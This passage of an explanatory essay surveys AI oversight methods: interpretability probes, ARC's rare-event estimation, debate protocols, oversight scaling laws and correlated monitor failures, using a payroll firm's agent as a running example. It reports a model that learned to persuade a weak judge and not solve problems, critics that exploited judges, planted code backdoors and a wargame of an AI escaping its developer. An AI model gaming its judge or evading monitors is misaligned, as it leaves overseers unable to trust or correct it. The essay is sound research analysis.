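The argument about size is strongest against a complete explanation, which the payroll firm doesn't need. The firm may only want to know whether the agent used an employee's salary when it wrote a particular email. The answer could be short even if the agent is enormous, just as a mechanic can say whether the brakes failed without describing the whole car. Blackmail in one scenario is a similarly narrow question, and Gurnee and colleagues made real progress on it without explaining the other 90% of the model's activity.

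Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise tracing individual neurons and circuits, but they recommend another way of looking inside models, representation engineering, which studies and changes broad patterns of activity. The Jacobian lens, which averages over many contexts, is in some ways closer to representation engineering than to the approach they criticise. Their claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" looks too strong after the results of 2026, but their doubts about exceptions still stand.

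### Simple probes and several layers

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, but he has changed his mind. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that people who notice the flaws in behavioural tests often forget that internal methods have equally serious ones, including superposition and errors in the tools. He loosely defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect either kind of method to achieve that against an AI far more intelligent than people.

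Nanda would still use interpretability as one layer among several. An internal check is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the other checks, because it may then catch a model whose answers all look fine. It could also make deception riskier for a model, even if detection can't be guaranteed. For systems that come before superintelligence, he would start by monitoring the chain of thought, which he considers easier.

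His team has also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team advises choosing a task with a measurable result, trying the simplest methods first, and inventing new ones only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether Claude recognises tests, where pushing the model's activity in one direction worked better than more complex methods.

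In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". A probe gives each number in a layer's activity a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Developers choose the probe's weights by comparing examples with and without whatever they want to detect. The probe then raises an alert if its score passes a threshold. Computing the score for a layer with 10,000 numbers takes about 20,000 operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model needs about 810 billion operations to write one word fragment, so the probe adds almost no computation and a company could run it on everything its agents write.

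This is simple monitoring with an internal signal, and it has the familiar base-rate problem. It also needs examples to learn from. A developer has plenty of harmful user requests, but few or no cases of a model seriously trying to sabotage its developer. Researchers can create artificial cases, as Marks and colleagues did, and hope that real ones look similar inside the model.

### Estimates instead of explanations

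The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, no longer requires that a person be able to understand the explanation of a network. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation can be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm uses it to estimate how often the network will do something catastrophic.

Let M be the model and C a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. ARC wants to estimate the average of C(M(x)) over the inputs x that the model will receive. If a catastrophic output occurs once in a million inputs, finding one example by trying random inputs takes about a million runs.

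Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each of which holds once in a million runs. If the conditions are independent, all three hold together with a probability of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find this out. Somebody who knew about the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million runs in total. (In practice one would want perhaps 30 million, because a million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million event completely.)

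This saving is possible only if the three conditions are independent. If a single unusual instruction triggers all three, the catastrophe happens once in a million runs, a trillion times as often as estimated. ARC's methods often start by presuming independence. When that presumption is wrong, the explanation is meant to show the structure that links the conditions, so that the algorithm can correct its estimate.

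ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an algorithm can always do at least as well as random testing if it has the right explanation. In the time it takes to run the model 1/ε² times, its average squared error should be no more than

ε² × variance of the model's output

which is what random testing would achieve. With ε = 0.01, for instance, the algorithm has to match the accuracy of 10,000 runs in the time they would take. It must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't fully defined. Roughly, the algorithm may never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. ARC hopes that an algorithm that can match random testing on every network will do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

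In 2025 ARC found an algorithm that competes with random testing on some mathematical problems, such as estimating the size of a region with randomly chosen flat boundaries. ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports results for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of neural network. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates from the weights how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons it sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was greater for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N random tests, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

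But these networks were untrained. The method relies on their weights being random, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. The method also works less well on deeper networks, and in practice it often takes longer than random testing because nobody has optimised the software.

According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by a researcher at ARC, the organization has no complete way to describe the structure that training adds to a network and doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. It has also done little work on realistic inputs, or on defining what the detector should count as catastrophic. Even with these gaps filled, no practical inspection of a finished model would help if its weights were scrambled thoroughly enough. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that reading it reveals nothing useful beyond what it does with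 each input. ARC therefore wants to watch the structure form during training, which wouldn't help a firm that buys a finished model.

### Can a readable summary rule out rare behaviour?

An author can easily write a short summary stating that a danger is absent, such as "This agent never sends salaries outside the firm," but it is unclear how the author could know whether that is true.

A summary that describes a model well on average can miss the exception that matters. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a six-digit lock with one correct combination. The description "it never opens" is true of 999,999 of the million combinations, so it is accurate by any ordinary measure, but it is useless to someone worried about the one combination that opens the lock.

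Understanding most of a model has the same weakness. Nanda asks how an investigator who finds no sign of deception would know they hadn't missed it, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. If a summary correctly explains what the payroll vendor's agents do in 99.9% of ten million tasks a month, 10,000 tasks remain unexplained, and a leak that happens once a month could easily be among them.

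A readable summary can rule out a behaviour if the reason it gives doesn't depend on the rest of the model. For example, an agent without credentials for the salary database can't access it, whatever its weights contain, provided it can't get credentials elsewhere. An overseer can also rely on the short conclusion of a long argument if a computer checks the argument, as with proof-carrying code. ARC is trying to do something similar with probabilities, so that an overseer would read one number and rely on the algorithm that produced it. Nobody can yet do this for a large trained model. For now, a worrying internal reading can be a good reason to delay a release, but a reading that shows no problem is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

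## Can a weaker judge check a stronger system?

An overseer who can't follow how a system reached an answer may still be able to check the answer. A customer can test a new key in the door without knowing how the locksmith cut it. For some mathematical problems, checking takes so much less work than solving that the solver's ability hardly matters. In scalable oversight, a weaker judge evaluates a stronger system, usually with AI help. Researchers are trying to give the judge a similar advantage on questions that have no quick check, such as whether a program is safe.

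### A check that takes under 1% of the work

Suppose a computer multiplies two square tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and claims that the product is C. The product has 100 million entries, and the schoolbook method takes 10,000 multiplications for each, or 10¹² in total. In the 1970s the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check the claim:

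1. Once C has arrived, pick a list r of 10,000 random digits, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two final results differ.

Multiplying a table by a list takes 10⁸ multiplications, so one trial takes about 3 × 10⁸. A correct C always passes because A(Br) equals (AB)r.

For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the computer returns 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the test finds the error. If r is (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and the test misses it.

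Each trial catches a wrong product at least half the time, however large the tables are. If an entry is wrong, one digit of r multiplies it. With the other digits held fixed, changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can match for at most one of the two values. After 20 trials, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million. The 20 trials take about 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, or 0.6% of the original work.

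This guarantee is the same whether C comes from a pocket calculator or a machine far more intelligent than any person. But the machine must not have access to r before it produces C, because it could use r to construct a wrong table that passes. Evaluators keep their test questions secret for a similar reason.

Comparing total wages with the bank statement is almost as easy, but the payroll firm has no similarly easy test for whether a code change is safe. One input that makes the program leak a salary proves it unsafe, but there may be no equally short proof that it is safe.

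### From interactive proofs to debate

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She shows the friend the balls, hides them behind her back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. After 20 right answers, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

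By 1990 computer scientists had proved that this kind of questioning can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A verifier who just reads a written proof can settle only problems in NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof short enough to check. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

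In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate in which two AI systems compete to convince a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. With perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE.

Debate helps because it narrows the dispute. Suppose one AI system claims that a firm's 1,024 payslips add up to £2.56 million. It must give a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and the opposing system points to it. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds only one payslip is left, which the judge can compare with the employee's contract. The judge has done ten additions and looked up one contract instead of checking 1,024 payslips.

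This depends on several assumptions. The question must be precise enough to have a right answer, so "is this total correct?" works better than "is this pay policy fair?" The judge must answer the small question at the end correctly. The two systems must compete, because the judge would hear no objections if they learned to cooperate. Arguing honestly must also be no harder than arguing dishonestly, an assumption that can fail even in mathematics.

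Suppose the first system claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opposing system can quickly learn from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such numbers. The opponent therefore knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which, and splitting a range further doesn't help. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also come up in experiments.

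*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with this problem. One system, the prover, still splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, now gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a part and state whether its estimate is too high or too low. If the direction is right, the prover earns a reward proportional to the error in the estimate.

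If one of ten claims is false and neither system can tell which, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 percentage point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that neither system can find.

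Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can do this with limited extra computation, but the bound grows quickly with the number of parts, q. It includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ should be small. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. If all 100 steps of an argument must hold, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to overturn the conclusion. The claim that salaries can't leave the payroll firm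 may be of this type, since a single open route would make it false.

The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly. The corrected theorem still assumes that the systems play well, so it can't show that training will teach them to.

### Early experiments

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only the few pixels the debaters chose. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

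In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Without help, human judges were 60% accurate and weaker AI models were 48% accurate. Debate raised these figures to 88% and 76%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with other methods on a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but results were mixed in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Much of the benefit in the first study may therefore have come from quotations that supplied missing facts, rather than from better reasoning about facts the judge already had.

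Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one system, the consultant, argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people who use AI at work are often in the judge's position. The engineer at the payroll firm is too, because only the agent explains its code changes. Many experiments make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would with an assistant that usually tries to be right.

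### How success depends on the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as models become more capable. They had language models play four games, with each model playing both overseer and opponent. They rated the models in each role on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 of 11 games. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

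| Game | Overseer's task | What happens as models improve | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one secret killer | Both roles improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | Attackers improve much faster than overseers | 10.0% |
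| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer | Overseers improve, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

Debate looks best in the table, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas an overseer acting at random would almost never win the other games.

The percentages are estimates from fitted curves. They assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 51% of the time.

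These are simple games, and the models misbehaved only because the researchers told them to. In the wargames, another AI model decided what happened, so the results may partly reflect which stories it judged plausible. The coding result is also less alarming than it looks, because more capable attackers produced working faults more often but were no better at getting them past the overseer.

The study is more useful for its method than for its exact figures. A developer could measure both slopes for its own monitor and find out whether the next model is likely to be too capable for it to oversee. Engels and colleagues also point out that small risks add up when oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If a company had a 10% chance of permanently losing control with each new generation of models, its chance of still being in control after seven generations would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

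### The experiments of 2026

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy of it acted as a critic but was free to agree. The weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. With three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. With the other two, it made no measurable difference.

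Critiques helped only in pairs where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of treating them as one more opinion. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added little benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable, which could explain the difference.

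Debate may be more valuable in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker AI judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the model's accuracy. When the model trained without a critic, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

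Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. With the critic, it also stayed close to its peak as training continued. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

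The researchers also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because the critic won almost every time when it could write as much as it liked. They instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it more when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. The word limit prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain.

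Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because each problem has one right answer. Kenton and colleagues expect that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive writing when a task involves values or ambiguity.

Debate may help people more than it helps weaker AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Roughly half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who questioned a single AI consultant didn't improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

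This is real progress from a poor start, but 57.6% is still only a little better than tossing a coin. When Carro and colleagues combined judgements in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Answers that people gave with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but these made up only 28% of the total, so a company that relied on them would need another way to decide most cases.

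AI judges didn't improve consistently after reading the debates. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the score of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

A less combative format than debate may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreements step by step until they reach a consensus, which the judge then reviews. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on average but made two stronger judges slightly worse. The consensus offers little reassurance if both models would have made the same mistake.

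### When AI overseers make the same mistakes

A company could also give the judge better tools. Transluce, one of the four groups assessing OpenAI, trains specialised AI assistants for oversight. Its approach relies on checking being easier than searching. For example, finding a prompt that makes a model give dangerous advice can take a huge number of attempts, but recognising dangerous advice is much easier. Another AI model can therefore score each attempt, and Transluce can use those scores to train the assistant to search better.

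Transluce trained a model with 8 billion parameters to describe what individual neurons respond to, and it did better than GPT-4, which is probably much larger. Transluce could measure this by comparing the activity each description predicted with the neuron's real activity. An overseer may therefore outperform a larger model at one narrow task without matching its general ability.

Ashby described this amplification with his example of mechanics and air-conditioners. But Goodhart's law applies to the assistant too if developers train the other model against the assistant's findings.

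As with other safeguards, using several AI overseers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If p is the share that each misses and c is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

p² + c × p(1 − p)

If the monitors are independent, c is 0 and 1% of harmful actions get past both. If c is 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. A company that assumed independence would then expect 10 of every 1,000 harmful actions to get through, but 55 would. The second monitor would miss 55% of the actions the first one missed, instead of 10%.

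In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models share mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy predicts. More capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for ability. As models improve, companies may rely more on AI overseers while getting less protection from each additional one.

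The panels in the study by Carro and colleagues had the same problem. Increasing a panel from three AI judges to seven didn't significantly improve its accuracy. When seven copies of the same model discussed a question, minority judges who were right abandoned the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it only 8.6% of the time. With a mix of models, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Forcing three copies to agree made them less accurate, so a company that uses several copies should probably count their separate votes.

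A company can plant harmful actions to estimate how often two monitors miss the same ones. If it plants 1,000 and each monitor misses 100, about 10 should get past both, assuming their misses are independent. If 55 get past both, the correlation between their misses is about 0.5. Using monitors that rely on different evidence may reduce this overlap more than using two models from different companies. For example, one monitor could read the agent's chain of thought while a simple program compares its network traffic with a list of approved addresses.

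### Do overseers need comparable understanding?

Some writers think that a large enough difference in ability undermines oversight, however good the tools are. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume, usually without stating it, that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can't judge whether an official's reasons are acceptable unless they can follow them. A parliament can't hold an agency to account unless it can assess the agency's work, and people can't effectively challenge a decision unless they can tell when it is arbitrary.

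These safeguards normally work independently. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but parliament can still question and replace its governor. Rost argues that the safeguards would fail together under a superintelligent AI, because they all depend on people being able to evaluate the system for themselves.

His main example is an AI with authority over people, which is a more extreme case than a company supervising an agent. But his point about accountability applies to both cases, since the payroll firm also needs some way to judge its agent's work.

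Ordinary life seems to offer many counterexamples. Most patients can't evaluate a surgeon's technique, and most passengers couldn't land an aircraft. Members of parliament usually know less about monetary policy than the central bank does. Laypeople manage in such cases by using a few different kinds of evidence:

| Experts | What laypeople can see | Who else can judge the experts |
|---|---|---|
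| Central bankers | Whether inflation is near its target | Economists outside the bank |
| Surgeons | Whether patients recover | Other surgeons |
| Pilots | Whether flights arrive safely | Examiners and accident investigators |
| Expert witnesses | How they answer questions in court | Experts for the other side |

Rost discusses a case in which outsiders evaluated a system they couldn't inspect. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, as long as the judges received warnings about its limits. The developer kept the formula secret, but researchers compared the program's predictions with what offenders later did and found that it was no more accurate than untrained volunteers with very little information.

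The COMPAS case and Freivalds's test show that an overseer can sometimes check a system without understanding its reasoning. Checking COMPAS required a record of outcomes, and Freivalds's test required a precise mathematical claim. This weakens Rost's argument more for accuracy than for legitimacy. Someone sent to prison can reasonably ask for a reason they can understand, even if the prediction behind the sentence was accurate.

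The table also suggests a narrower version of his argument that is harder to answer. The parliament or the patient may know very little, but someone with comparable expertise and different interests can judge the expert. If AI systems were more capable than any person, that role would fall to other AI systems, which may share the same errors. A record of good outcomes would also be less reassuring, because a sufficiently capable system might influence the figures people use to judge it, and a single failure could be too serious to learn from.

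Rost considers the objection that his method guarantees his conclusion. He uses standards from democratic theory, which already require citizens to understand and challenge those in power, so an AI that nobody can understand is bound to fail. He replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. That shows the standards can distinguish good arrangements from bad ones, but people can understand all of the institutions in his examples to some degree, so the examples don't show whether good evidence about outcomes could make up for a complete lack of understanding.

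He still suggests two ways to oversee such an AI. People could limit it to areas where they can judge it by its results, and they could have several systems check one another. The evidence on shared mistakes makes the second suggestion much weaker than it sounds, unless the systems really are different.

### Is this still simple monitoring?

Freivalds's test is simple enough to write in a few lines of code, and it gives a yes-or-no answer with a known chance of error.

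Debate is simple only for the judge. The judge may only have to compare one payslip with one contract, but it took two powerful models to find that payslip. Developers must also train the models, limit the length of their arguments and make sure that neither can win by exploiting the judge. If the judge relies on these measures without knowing whether they work, the easy final question could give the judge false confidence.

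A company can test even a complicated arrangement with a few simple measurements. Before using a critic, Elasky and colleagues would check whether it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The first check requires a set of problems with known answers. The payroll firm could build one from old bugs and known errors in tax calculations. This would be much harder for open-ended research or long-term business advice, where experts may disagree about the right answer for years.
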